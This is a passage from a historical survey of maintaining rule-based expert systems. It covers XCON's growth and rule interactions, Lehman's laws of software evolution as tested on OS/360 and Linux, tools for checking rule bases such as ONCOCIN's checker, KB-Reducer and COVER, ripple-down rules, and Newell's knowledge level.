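| Rules for fetching more details of a component removed | −50 |
| Rules saved by merging, generalising and simplifying | −150 |
| Rules for new abilities | +25 |
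| Rules to replace the LISP procedures | +25 |
| **Rewritten version, June 1980** | **500** |
| Second pass for incomplete orders | +50 |
| Special requirements of individual customers | +100 |
| Floor layout | +100 |
| Knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing | +100 |
| **December 1980** | **850** |

The team merged and simplified rules, which cut the program by 150 rules, a fifth of its original size. The extra rules had not made XCON fail, and testing it on orders would not have revealed them, but they made more work for anyone who had to read the program. McDermott was surprised by how long the rewrite took and how much smaller the program became.

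The additions in the second half of 1980 went smoothly. In July a factory manager complained that XCON always added missing components to an order. McDermott had considered this one of the program's main purposes, but when an order was incomplete, as about 20% were, the factories assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. The team changed XCON so that it noted which components lacked something they needed and then configured the order again without those components. The work took less than a person-month.

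The next request concerned customers who ordered many nearly identical systems and wanted them arranged to suit a particular use. The team added about 100 rules for this. When a customer's requirement was relevant, these rules changed working memory to satisfy it, and the ordinary configuration rules then continued. McDermott reported that both abilities had required virtually no change to existing rules, although nobody had planned for either. He took this as support for the common claim that people can extend rule-based programs a little at a time.

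He also concluded that adding knowledge a little at a time was likely to make a rule base "convoluted" and so harder for its maintainers to understand. He saw no way to avoid this while the program was growing, because experts revealed what they knew only in response to mistakes. Once they had revealed most of it, a rewrite could restore much of the clarity, and he expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

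The rules for customers' requirements show how both conclusions can be true. Developers could leave the ordinary rules alone because the new rules changed the facts on which the old ones acted. This made the program easy to extend, but a maintainer could no longer learn everything that affected an old rule's behaviour by reading it. If XCON put a component in an odd place, the maintainer might find nothing unusual in the rule that placed it, because the cause could be any of the hundred rules that might have changed working memory beforehand.

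By December XCON was larger than it had been before the rewrite. Programs that aren't built from rules grow this way too. Meir Lehman had already proposed, as a law of software evolution, that programs in use become more complex unless someone works to simplify them.

### Counting pairs of rules

Subtasks limited how many rules a maintainer had to consider together. According to a 1983 analysis by McDermott, XCON had about 2,400 rules by then, with about nine in each subtask.

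Any two rules might interact, and *n* rules form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 2,400 rules, that is 2,878,800 pairs. If a rule can compete only with rules in its own subtask, and each subtask has *k* rules, then there are *n*/*k* subtasks with *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs each, or *n*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs in total. With nine rules to a subtask, this gives 9,600 pairs, about 300 times fewer.

The difference widens as the program grows, because doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs without subtasks but only doubles it with subtasks of constant size. This benefit depends on new knowledge going into new subtasks, and it shrinks if authors keep adding special cases to an old one. A single subtask with 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, more than half as many as all of XCON's subtasks together would contain at nine rules each.

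The smaller total also leaves out the many pairs of XCON rules in which one rule produces a result that another uses later, in a different subtask. It counts only pairs that can match at the same moment and therefore compete in conflict resolution. McDermott notes, for example, that before XCON could place a module in a backplane, it must already have assigned the boxes to cabinets and chosen the cables between backplanes. It used both results to calculate the length of the connection, and it used the box assignments to determine how much panel space was available. Changing the rules for assigning boxes could therefore affect which modules fitted, even though the two sets of rules never competed.

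OPS5 did not enforce the boundaries between XCON's subtasks either. *RuleWorks*, a guide to another rule language, points out that any OPS5 rule could match, change or delete items anywhere in working memory. The subtasks' rules stayed separate only because rule writers put the right two conditions into each one. A rule without those conditions would still have been legal and could have fired at any stage.

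The same 1983 analysis covered PTRANS, a program for managing the manufacture of Digital's computers, which lacked XCON's clear divisions. It had 700 rules that cut across subtasks with no organising principle. Those rules alone form 244,650 pairs. By this crude measure, PTRANS gave a maintainer about 25 times as many possible clashes to consider as XCON did, though it had fewer than a third as many rules. Both programs consisted of if-then rules, so the notation cannot explain the difference. XCON had an advantage because experts already divided its task into steps, which came in a fairly fixed order.

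### Maintainers who had not written the rules

In 1980 Digital began hiring a group to take over XCON. Five of its twelve members were to maintain and develop the rules. Their programming experience ranged from almost none to a great deal, and McDermott found that they took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5. By October two members had extended XCON to a second model of computer.

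In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit describes the handover from Digital's side and makes it sound harder. Most of the group were engineers without expertise in artificial intelligence, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over maintenance. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because learning to write OPS5 was only part of learning to maintain XCON. The group probably spent the rest of the year learning the program itself and the computers it configured, though Polit also blames their inexperience with expert systems generally.

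The same thing happened with XSEL, a program that helped salespeople choose components to suit a customer and passed the resulting order to XCON. Carnegie Mellon designed XSEL and delivered it to Digital, but XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so Digital had to train more people. It then set up a formal training programme, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updated would soon be obsolete.

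Polit reported that XCON had 2,500 rules, close to McDermott's figure for 1983. By then it handled every VAX-11 computer that Digital made in the United States, along with some other machines. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

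Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about twelve every working day. If each subtask still had nine rules, the maintainers had to check each changed rule against eight others, or about a hundred pairs a day. Checking each changed rule against the whole rule base would have meant more than 70,000 pairs a day. A team could manage a hundred, but only if it could trust the boundaries between subtasks and quickly tell what each of the other eight rules was for.

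Digital could not have avoided most of this work by writing better rules, because new computers and components would have forced changes in any configuration program. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate, in a paper on AT&T's PROSE configurator, that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. Wright still considered the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid to be XCON's most serious drawback. The evidence against XCON's rule-based form is that changes became harder to make, which the rate of change does not explain by itself.

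### RIME and explicit control

In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare". They cite an explanation from Soloway and colleagues that the functions and roles of rules in large rule-based systems were usually not well specified, so people had trouble understanding and modifying them.

XCON's rules were already hard to classify neatly in 1980, when McDermott, who knew the program best, sorted its 480 configuration rules by function. He counted 156 that placed or connected components, 127 that dealt with missing ones, 96 that started a subtask, 54 that fetched information and 47 that did calculations. He called the classification rough because many rules had two functions. Seven years later, a maintainer faced thirteen times as many rules and had to work out the function of each from its conditions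 and actions.

Conflict resolution also obscured which rules were exceptions to others. To discover that Rule 7 for power supplies was an exception to Rule 2, maintainers had to compare the two rules' conditions and remember how the interpreter chose between them. This was easy enough when a subtask had a few rules, but it became harder as special cases accumulated, especially for people who had not been there when an expert explained why a special case was necessary.

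As a remedy, Digital began writing a successor, XCON-in-RIME, in a new rule-based language called RIME. RIME made control explicit by asking authors to state what part each rule played in the work, so that maintainers would no longer have to reconstruct it from the interpreter's behaviour.

Yen and colleagues developed a related idea in their own system, CLASP, and their examples show what explicit control can look like. In CLASP, a rule's action names an operation, such as displaying a car's status, and separate methods describe how to carry it out in different situations. One method displays a warning if the tyre pressure is low, and another does so if the brake fluid is low. The programmer also declares how CLASP should choose when several methods apply. For the car, CLASP should run all of them, because the driver needs to see every warning.

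An author using CLASP could define an operation called "assign power supply", write a general method and another for unibus adaptors, and declare that only the most specific method should run, which would be the right choice for XCON's power supplies. A maintainer would then find the exception beside the general case, with the principle for choosing between them written down. OPS5 applied one strategy to the entire program, so authors had to add conditions and control items to get different behaviour in different places.

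CLASP still leaves some choices hidden. If an author declares nothing, it follows any stated preferences, then specificity, and finally picks the method defined last. Moving a method within the file could therefore change the result, much as moving one of five rules to the front broke the addition program. CLASP determines which method is more specific from the class definitions. This is more reliable than counting conditions, but readers may have to consult those definitions as well as the methods. The argument that CLASP improves maintenance rests on a simple example, far smaller than a rule base of 6,200 rules.

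XCON was the right size of program for Soloway and colleagues to study. They compared it with XCON-in-RIME, the new version that Digital was still writing, and assessed the new version's potential to be easier to maintain. They could judge whether its design addressed the difficulties of the old one, but they could not measure how it would hold up after several years in which maintainers changed half its rules annually. The 1980 rewrite gives a reason for caution, because it had also produced a clearer program, and within about six months maintainers had added more rules than the rewrite had removed.

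The assessment was not independent either, because Judy Bachant, one of its three authors, also wrote a chapter on RIME. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) lists that chapter as published in 1988, a year after the assessment, with a title that still describes RIME as "preliminary work".

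## Laws of software evolution, 1974–2026

Programs in ordinary languages also become harder to change as they age, so XCON's maintenance problems don't by themselves show that rules were to blame. Meir Lehman began studying this at IBM in 1969. According to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), IBM took little notice, but in 1974 Lehman presented three "laws" of how programs change over the years, and by 1996 there were eight. If these laws hold for every long-lived program, much of XCON's decline would have happened in any notation.

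### The OS/360 data

The first laws came from studying OS/360, an operating system for IBM's large computers. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) analysed 21 of its releases. They knew each release's date, its size in modules (separate pieces of the program) and the number of modules programmers had handled since the previous release.

OS/360 grew by about 200 modules per release. Its programmers handled about eleven modules a day throughout, despite major changes in methods, tools and staffing, but each release required them to handle a larger share of the program. Belady and Lehman fitted this share with the formula 0.14 + 0.0012*R*², where *R* is the number of the release, and the total number of modules with 760 + 200*R*. At release 10, these formulas give 2,760 modules, of which programmers handled 26%, or about 720. At release 20, they give 4,760 modules,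 with 62% handled, or about 2,950. The same amount of growth thus took about four times as much handling, which at eleven modules a day is nearly 270 days of work instead of 65.

Belady and Lehman measured complexity by the share of modules handled in each release, but admitted that this was "clearly inadequate" because it did not separate the program's organisation from the nature of the work. A release that renamed something used everywhere would count as complex even if the program was well organised. They also noticed that programmers handled a larger share of the system when they worked faster. They inferred that teams under pressure tended to remove the symptoms of a fault rather than its cause, and people involved in the project confirmed this.

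OS/360 also seemed to have a limit on how much it could grow in one release. All but three releases added fewer than about 400 modules. The first of the three was so poor that it needed an unplanned clean-up release. The other two ran late and performed disappointingly, and after the last of them, release 20, OS/360 split into at least two systems.

Belady and Lehman also proposed a model of why programs become harder to understand as they age. In it, each round of repairs removes some faults and introduces equally many new ones, so the total stays the same. But the program comes to contain faults from the original design, faults from repairs to the design, faults from repairs to those repairs, and so on. The number of these classes of fault doubles with every round. They argued that a maintainer must know such a program's history as well as its present state to understand it completely.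 The notes that TEIRESIAS collected for MYCIN preserved some of that history.

### Programs that have to change

Lehman at first applied the laws only to large programs. In Belady and Lehman, in *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, "large" refers to variety rather than length: a large program reflects so many human activities that no individual can grasp all of it. This definition was hard to apply, and programs of similar size could behave differently. In 1980 Lehman therefore divided programs into three types according to the problem they solve:

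- *S-type* programs have a fixed specification, so one can prove whether they are correct. A program that adds two numbers is an example.
- *P-type* programs tackle a problem that people can state exactly but cannot feasibly solve exactly, such as choosing the best move in chess. They rely on approximations, which people may later improve.
- *E-type* programs carry out or model some activity in the real world, such as running a payroll. The world changes, so the program must change too.

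The laws now cover only E-type programs. XCON was clearly one of these, since about half of its rules changed every year. The five-rule program for adding digits that Davis and King criticised is S-type. It was hard to follow from the start, so prolonged maintenance cannot be the only reason rule-based programs are hard to understand.

In brief, the eight laws are:

1. *Continuing change*: an E-type program becomes less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it.
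2. *Increasing complexity*: it becomes more complex and harder to change unless people work to prevent this.
3. *Self-regulation*: feedback keeps its growth close to a steady trend.
4. *Conservation of organisational stability*: the rate of work on it tends to stay constant.
5. *Conservation of familiarity*: the need for people to stay familiar with it limits its growth.
6. *Continuing growth*: it must gain new functions to keep its users satisfied.
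7. *Declining quality*: it seems to get worse unless people adapt it to changes in its surroundings.
8. *Feedback system*: its development involves feedback among many people, at several levels.

The first law applies even to a program that was perfect on its first day, because some of its assumptions about the world would later become false. Using the program also gives people new ideas about what it could do. They usually alter the existing program instead of replacing it, and Belady and Lehman thought the trouble started there. For any single change, altering a few lines is cheaper than rebuilding, but that comparison is misleading when the changes never stop.

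The second law follows from the way programmers add functions. A programmer in a hurry puts a new function wherever it will work, and after many such additions the original design is hard to recognise. The law allows for work that reverses the damage, such as the 1980 rewrite of XCON.

According to the fifth law in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997), developers, sales staff and users must all maintain their "mastery" of what a program contains and how it behaves. Growing too fast reduces that mastery, so the average growth per release should stay about constant. The law therefore limits how quickly a program can change, but its total size may keep increasing. An earlier version set a safe limit on growth between releases, such as 400 modules for OS/360.

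### Turski's model of slowing growth

Władysław Turski, one of Lehman's collaborators, expressed the effect of complexity on growth in a formula. If *S*(*n*) is the size of release *n* in modules, and *E* is a constant that represents the effort put into each release, then

*S*(*n* + 1) = *S*(*n*) + *E*/*S*(*n*)².

Israeli and Feitelson explain in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that the square of a program's size represents the need to consider every possible interaction. The arithmetic is the same as for the pairs of rules in XCON. If *E* is 200 million, a program with 1,000 modules gains 200 in its next release, one with 2,000 gains 50, and one with 4,000 gains about 12. In the long run, size grows with the cube root of the number of releases, so doubling a program's size takes about eight times as many releases.

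Lehman and colleagues published sizes for 21 releases of a financial transaction system from the company Logica, which grew from 977 modules to 2,699. Starting at 977 with *E* set to 300 million, the model gives 2,712 modules at the last release, close to the actual size. But it gives 2,208 at release 11, when the program had 1,902. A smaller *E* fits the middle better but ends too low. One reason is that effort per release wasn't constant. Version 7.0A added 381 modules, more than version 2.0A had added when the program was less than half the size. Lehman and colleagues concluded only that the Logica data did "not contradict" the laws.

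Whether a system's growth appears to slow also depends on the time scale. OS/360 grew by a roughly constant amount per release, which does not match Turski's formula. The slowdown appears only in Belady and Lehman's plot of its size against days, because releases came further and further apart.

### Why Linux kept growing

Linux allowed a much more detailed test because anyone can examine its source code. In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Godfrey and Tu studied 96 versions of its kernel, the central part of the operating system, from March 1994 to January 2000. They found that growth accelerated. They had expected it to slow, especially since many of the programmers were volunteers and might neglect tidying up in favour of more interesting work. The formula that best fitted the number of lines, not counting comments and blanks, was 0.21*X*² + 252*X* + 90,055, where *X* is the number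 of days since version 1.0. By this formula, Linux gained about 250 lines a day at the start and more than 1,100 a day by January 2000.

More than half of this code consisted of drivers, which let the system work with particular devices such as network cards. Godfrey and Tu point out that drivers can be long and complicated but are relatively independent of one another and of the rest of the system. Much of the remaining code supported particular kinds of processor. Any one working copy of Linux included only 15–50% of the source files. Someone adding a network card driver did not need to consider every other driver, so Turski's squared term greatly overstated the work. XCON's subtasks similarly reduced the amount of other code a programmer had to consider when making a change.

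Israeli and Feitelson extended the record to 810 versions, up to August 2008. Growth accelerated until version 2.5 and was closer to linear after that. They found some support for conservation of familiarity. Successive development versions usually came out only days apart, so a programmer who knew one could expect little change in the next. Version 2.4 was badly delayed because developers put too many new features into it. But major versions differed so much that many users stayed with an old one for years, which is hard to reconcile with the law. The law seems to describe how much change people can comfortably absorb better than how much developers release.

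Linux also grew by bringing in more people, so its growth does not show that anyone understood all of it. The maintainers who decide which changes to accept can still become overloaded. Zhou, Chen and Mockus (2017) mention workloads of 487 proposed changes in two weeks and hundreds of emails a day, and warn that the overload could get worse as a popular project's code and community grow.

### Did Linux become more complex?

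Israeli and Feitelson also measured complexity directly, using McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of branch points in a piece of code plus one. A function (a named block of code that does one job) has a complexity of 1 if it runs straight through and 3 if it contains two if-statements. Their result depended on how they combined the figures.

| Measure of complexity in Linux | Early value | Later value | Trend |
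|---|---|---|---|
| Median per function | 4 (1994) | 2 (from 2003) | Simpler |
| Share of functions above 10 | 15% (version 1.0) | About 8% (recent versions) | Simpler |
| Functions at 50 or more | 15 (version 1.0) | 400 (version 2.6) | More complex |

Total complexity also rose, but more slowly than the number of functions. The average per function fell partly because programmers added many short functions, which does not make the old, complicated ones easier to read. But developers also simplified some existing functions. One function that interpreted requests to devices had reached a complexity of several hundred because it listed every request as a separate case. Developers replaced the list with a table, which reduced the function's measured complexity to 6. Critics of McCabe's measure say that a table can be about as complex as the list it replaces. Israeli and Feitelson accept that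 the measure does not count tables, but suggest that this one was easier to understand and maintain.

They concluded that the second law is very hard to prove or disprove, because rising complexity fits the law and so does falling complexity if someone has worked to reduce it. The law of declining quality allows the same exception. A combined index of maintainability improved over the years, but it relies heavily on averages per function, so the many short functions raised it too.

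Herraiz and colleagues found less support for the second law, increasing complexity. Their review lists nine entries for studies of open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and alter. All nine support continuing change and continuing growth. Eight at least partly contradict increasing complexity, and the ninth, a qualitative review, supports all the laws it considered. The laws of organisational stability and familiarity also failed in most cases, while the other three laws had mixed results or were hard to test.

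The eight-to-one count is weaker evidence against increasing complexity than it appears, because most of the eight studies did not measure complexity directly. In several, the researchers measured only size and reasoned that complexity could not be hindering a program whose growth was accelerating. The Linux drivers are a good reason to doubt this, because people can keep adding separate parts to a program while its older parts get harder to change. Herraiz and colleagues also count Linux against the law because its average complexity fell, but Israeli and Feitelson thought the work done to reduce complexity seemed to support the law.

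The type of organisation may matter too. Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 thesis by Pirzada that compared three branches of the operating system Unix. The commercial branch grew more slowly as it got larger, as Lehman expected, but the research and academic branches grew rapidly. Pirzada blamed the deterioration on commercial pressure, which XCON's maintainers also faced.

Average complexity would be a poor guide to how hard a rule base is to understand. Most of XCON's difficulty came from interactions between its rules, so its average per rule could have stayed low while the number of rules grew. The closest equivalent to these interactions in ordinary programs is common coupling, in which separate parts of a program read and change the same shared data, as rules do with working memory. Israeli and Feitelson left coupling out of their study because it was extremely difficult to trace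 completely. Their evidence that the typical Linux function became simpler therefore does not cover this kind of complexity.

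## Tools for finding clashes between rules, 1982–2000

In most software, it is hard to trace how parts of a program affect each other through shared data. This should be easier with rules, because they all have the same form and name the items they test and change, so a separate program can read and compare them. From 1982, researchers built checkers that did this without running the rule base. Others looked for ways to group or arrange rules so that maintainers had fewer clashes to consider.

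### What checkers look for

Most checkers look for some or all of six faults. The table gives an example of each, using rules for a benefits office that classes savings as low, medium or high.

| Fault | First rule | Second rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | If income is low, grant aid | If the claimant is a student, refuse aid | A low-income student gets both decisions |
| Redundancy | If the claimant is a student and under 25, refuse aid | If the claimant is under 25 and a student, refuse aid | Someone may later change one copy and miss the other |
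| Subsumption | If the claimant is a student, refuse aid | If the claimant is a student and under 25, refuse aid | The second rule adds nothing |
| Circularity | If the claimant gets housing aid, record a low income | If the claimant has a low income, give housing aid | Neither rule can fire unless someone enters one of the two facts |
| Unreachable rule | If the claimant is a student, set the category to "education" | If the category is "eduction", refuse aid | The misspelling stops the second rule from ever firing |
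| Missing rule | If savings are low, grant aid | If savings are high, refuse aid | Claimants with medium savings get no decision |

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) calls these findings anomalies rather than errors, because someone still has to decide whether anything is wrong. In the subsumption example, the second rule may be harmless, or whoever wrote the rules may have left a condition out of the first.

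Some anomalies are deliberate. A checker would report a conflict between rules A and B in the earlier benefits example, although B is an intended exception to A. Preece and colleagues think a checker should still warn about rules that depend on the interpreter preferring the exception, since these could give wrong results under a different interpreter.

### Checking a table of drug doses

An early and influential checker was written for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, explain how it worked:

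1. Collect all the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs.
2. List every item that their conditions test.
3. Make a table of all possible combinations of those items' values, showing which rules apply to each and what they conclude.
4. Report combinations where rules disagree, where they duplicate one another, or where no rule applies.

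One example has seven rules for the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The rules test whether the patient's blood counts allow a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. These three yes-or-no tests give eight combinations. A checking program found two redundant rules for one combination, a conflict for another, and no rule for two others.

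The conflict concerned patients with low blood counts who were past their first cycle of chemotherapy but in their first cycle since radiation. Rule 69 reduced the dose because of the blood counts, and Rule 600 did not. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on which rule it tried first. For the two gaps, the checker could draft the missing rules in English and leave the dose for the system's builders to fill in.

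Rule 76 also overlapped with two other rules, but the checker did not report a conflict. The rule's author had labelled it as a default, which ONCOCIN tried only after the normal rules had failed. The checker needed this label to recognise a deliberate exception, because it could not identify one from the conditions alone.

During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules. Most of these arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. The checker once proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. While discussing why, the team realised that several yes-or-no items were really different values of a single item. Doctors and programmers both found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of separate rules.

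This method works only while the tables are small. With 49 items that can each take three values, a complete table would have 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³. ONCOCIN kept its tables smaller by dividing its rules into contexts. The checker also looked at each table separately, so it could miss faults that arose through a chain of rules.

### Following chains of rules

Suppose a university has these four rules:

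- A member who is enrolled is a student.
- A student without a degree is an undergraduate.
- Anyone who is enrolled and has no degree is an undergraduate.
- A member who teaches is staff.

If only members can enrol, the second and third rules cover the same people. Comparing their conditions does not reveal this, because one tests for "student" and the other for "enrolled". A checker has to trace "student" back to the facts that establish it.

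KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, does this for every conclusion in a rule base. It starts with the rules that test only facts supplied by the user, and records the smallest sets of facts that lead to each conclusion. It then uses those sets to work out what the next rules depend on, and continues until it has covered every rule. In the university example, it reports that either the second or the third rule is unnecessary. If the user has declared that nobody can be both a student and staff, KB-Reducer also warns that an enrolled member who teaches would be both. The university then has to decide whether the rules are wrong or students may teach.

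Ginsberg's *Knowledge-Base Reduction* (1988) showed that this method can in principle find every contradiction and redundancy in rule bases with the expressive power of simple propositional logic. But the number of sets can grow exponentially. Each fact in a set can be true, false or absent, so *n* facts allow 3*ⁿ* sets, or about 847 billion for 25 facts. Real rule bases produce far fewer. KB-Reducer checked one with 570 rules in ten hours, generating 35,000 sets.

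COVER, a checker that Preece's group built, saves time when looking for missing rules by combining only items that existing rules connect. For a 144-rule program with the 49 items mentioned above, it generated about 11,000 combinations. However, it may fail to detect a missing rule that would be the first to connect two items.

Practical checkers for a language like OPS5 can find many rules that can never fire, but no checker can find them all, however long it runs. OPS5 rules can keep creating new items, so given enough memory they can imitate any ordinary program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A programmer could translate any program into rules and add one more rule that fires only when the program has finished. A checker that could always determine whether that last rule can fire could also determine whether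 the program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

KB-Reducer and COVER also check rules as if they only added facts and never removed them. This makes them poorly suited to the benefits office case, where rule C caused the fault by removing an item that rules A and B needed. A checker that ignored removals would report A and B, which work as intended, and find nothing wrong with C.

### What checkers found and missed

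Preece and a colleague ran COVER on five finished rule bases whose developers had already tested them by other means. One, a NASA program, diagnosed faults in a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts. COVER found a rule in it that could never fire. The rule's author had typed "off" instead of "on", so the rule required the automatic steering to be off while the gyroscopes were on, which could not happen.

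*Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) reproduces some of the results for COVER. In TAPES, a program for selecting products, all 16 missing rules and all five subsumed rules that COVER reported were real errors. In DISPLAN, a health-care planning program, only 17 of the 59 reported missing rules and four of the nine reported subsumed rules were real errors. Some reports of missing rules were for situations where the developers wanted the program to do nothing. COVER was therefore useful for both programs, but DISPLAN's maintainers had many more false alarms to sort through.

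These results do not show how many errors COVER missed. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet measured this for other tools in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*. Experienced developers planted 77 faults across three copies of GIBUS, a 207-rule program for managing satellite batteries. A consistency checker found 30 of them, a simple completeness checker 26, and a tool that generated and ran test cases 25. Together the tools found 55, or 71%.

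The tools were good at finding different faults. The completeness checker found five of the six deleted rules, while the other two tools found none. A test run found one of the ten wrong numbers, and the other nine went undetected. Consistency checking is generally weak at finding such errors, since a rule base that sets MYCIN's age limit for tetracycline at 7 is just as consistent as one that sets it at 8.

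People took about two hours to analyse the consistency checker's results for each copy of GIBUS, compared with two days for the test results. But Preece and colleagues had a correct version of GIBUS for comparison, which maintainers normally lack. Few other studies had compared such tools on realistic programs. In *Building the Right System Right*, Preece later described what was known about how well checking methods worked as "very restricted and sparse".

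### Adding a rule to the Hubble telescope's software

Maintainers also need to know which existing rules a new one might affect. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes this problem in Transformation, an OPS5 program that converted astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed data that schedulers needed. Transformation went into operation in December 1985. Eight months later, its main designer handed it over to someone with little previous involvement in the project.

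The program had seven main goals, and the rules for each goal or subgoal were in a separate file. A newcomer adding a rule for merging exposures could copy from several examples in that file, but the file did not show what else the new rule might affect. For example, one rule for merging exposures relabeled certain pairs as unmerged, and a rule in the file for merging alignments tested for that label. A change to the first rule could therefore affect the second.

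Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing a network with an arrow from each rule that creates an item to every rule that tests for it. When a new rule creates or deletes an item, the maintainer should check the other rules that test for it, because after a deletion they may no longer match. This check would have caught the fault in the benefits office, because rules A and B both test for the item that rule C deletes.

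The network shows which rules a change might affect, whatever the data, so the list could be long. The group also suggested measuring how closely connected a rule base is by dividing the number of arrows by the square of the number of rules. In 1987 they had not yet built the tool.

To reduce how much a maintainer had to consider, Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, devised an algorithm that sorts rules into groups. They advised maintainers to focus on the facts that carry information between groups. In the bus pass example, "is an adult" would be such a fact if the rule about age were in one group and the rules about passes in another. A maintainer could then rewrite the first group without reading the second, as long as the fact kept its meaning. XCON's subtasks divided rules in a similar way, but its developers had to choose the subtasks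 themselves.

Jacob and Froscher studied existing rule bases and found that the connections between rules and facts had the structure their method needed. An earlier version of the method grouped rules by how many facts they shared and how they used them. Lindenmayer and colleagues considered this measure of relatedness rather arbitrary, and pointed out that rules could still interact in subtle ways within or between groups. Grouping would not have prevented the lost benefits cases, for example, because A, B and C share most of their facts and would probably end up in the same group.

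### Ripple-down rules

In Sydney, Paul Compton and colleagues looked for a way to correct rules without searching the whole rule base for side effects. They had spent years maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program that had interpreted thyroid tests since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. Menzies cites Compton's report that one expert system always needed one more significant change to argue that written knowledge may never settle, even when the subject is stable. XCON's maintainers, by contrast, could attribute many of their changes to new computers.

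Compton and Jansen thought the trouble came from the way experts explain their decisions. Experts justify why a conclusion is correct rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context. A doctor might say that a high hormone level shows a patient has one disease rather than another. That reason may be adequate for this patient, but if a programmer turns it into a general rule, the rule may also fire for patients the doctor did not have in mind.

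*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) contrasts Compton's solution with the usual expectation that thorough analysis at the start would produce a complete model. Ripple-down rules form a tree, and each case follows a single path through it. When a rule's conditions hold, the interpreter goes on to the exceptions to that rule. When they do not, it goes to the next alternative. The conclusion comes from the last rule on the path whose conditions held. The system stores each rule with the case that prompted someone to write it.

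The benefits office could build its rules this way:

1. Ann has a low income and is not a student. An official enters the rule "if income is low, grant aid", and the program stores Ann's case with it.
2. Ben is a low-income student without children, and the program wrongly grants aid. It lists the differences between Ben and Ann. The official chooses "student" and adds an exception to the first rule that refuses aid.
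3. Cara is a low-income student with children, and the program refuses aid but makes no referral. It lists the differences between Cara and Ben. The official chooses "has children" and adds an exception to the second rule that refuses aid and refers Cara to the children's office.

The third rule cannot change the result for Ann, whose case never reaches it, or for Ben, who has no children. Conflict resolution is unnecessary because each rule's place in the tree determines when it applies. The original method gives only one conclusion per case, so the third rule must include both the refusal and the referral. The official can see this while writing the rule, because the program has just displayed the refusal it will replace.

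The new exception can still have side effects. Suppose another student has children who are too old for the allowance, and the program had correctly refused aid without a referral. The exception would now add a referral. But only cases that reach the second rule can change, so the official has to check only those earlier cases.

When Compton's group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, the new version needed about 550 rules, which were simpler than the old ones. The rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the group had already collected the knowledge once. But a later program, PEIRS, also went into routine hospital use and commented on about 100 laboratory reports a day. It went out of use because a new hospital information system could not exchange cases with it.

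A tree of exceptions is harder to read as a whole. The office's third rule is "if the claimant has children, refuse aid and refer", which is misleading unless the reader also knows the two rules above it. To learn who is refused aid, a reader has to follow every branch. The same knowledge may have to appear in several places. If a new law gave aid to all carers, the official would have to add it separately for carers whose income is not low, for low-income student carers with children, and for low-income student carers without children. An official who made each correction only after a wrong decision might not discover the third place until long after fixing the first.

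## Knowledge-level modelling as a remedy, 1982–2000

Even with checkers and ripple-down rules, maintainers still had to study a program rule by rule. In the 1980s another group of researchers argued that single rules were the wrong level at which to understand a program. They wanted a shorter description of the program's knowledge and how it carried out its task. They also came to expect knowledge engineers, the people who interview experts and write rules, to build models of their own. Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Heuristic Classification"* that knowledge engineers had once viewed themselves as priests who wrote down the experts' word and added nothing to it.

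### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers can describe a computer as circuits, as logic or as a program, and a programmer does not need to know about the circuits. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program. At this level a system has only goals, knowledge and possible actions. Its behaviour follows what Newell called the principle of rationality, which states that if a system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The idea appeared in a journal in 1982 and became the starting point for much of the later work.

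A knowledge-level description omits how the program stores its knowledge. The description of the benefits program includes the goals of deciding every claim and referring students with children, and the knowledge that low-income students get no aid. The program should therefore give a low-income student with children both a refusal and a referral, but the version made of rules A, B and C gave only the referral. The description is useful as a specification because it makes the missing refusal easy to recognise as a fault, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict what the program did. Newell called the knowledge level an approximation and held that a full account of an intelligent system needs the program level too.

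The principle of rationality also leaves many choices open. Suppose a program has to find out why a car will not start. It can either ask about the headlights or have someone measure a voltage. Both may reveal the fault, so the principle allows either. If the program also has a goal of saving effort, it should ask about the headlights. Newell added several such refinements but concluded that no set of them would settle every case. Builders of expert systems needed a more definite account of how to carry out a task.

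### Methods for kinds of task

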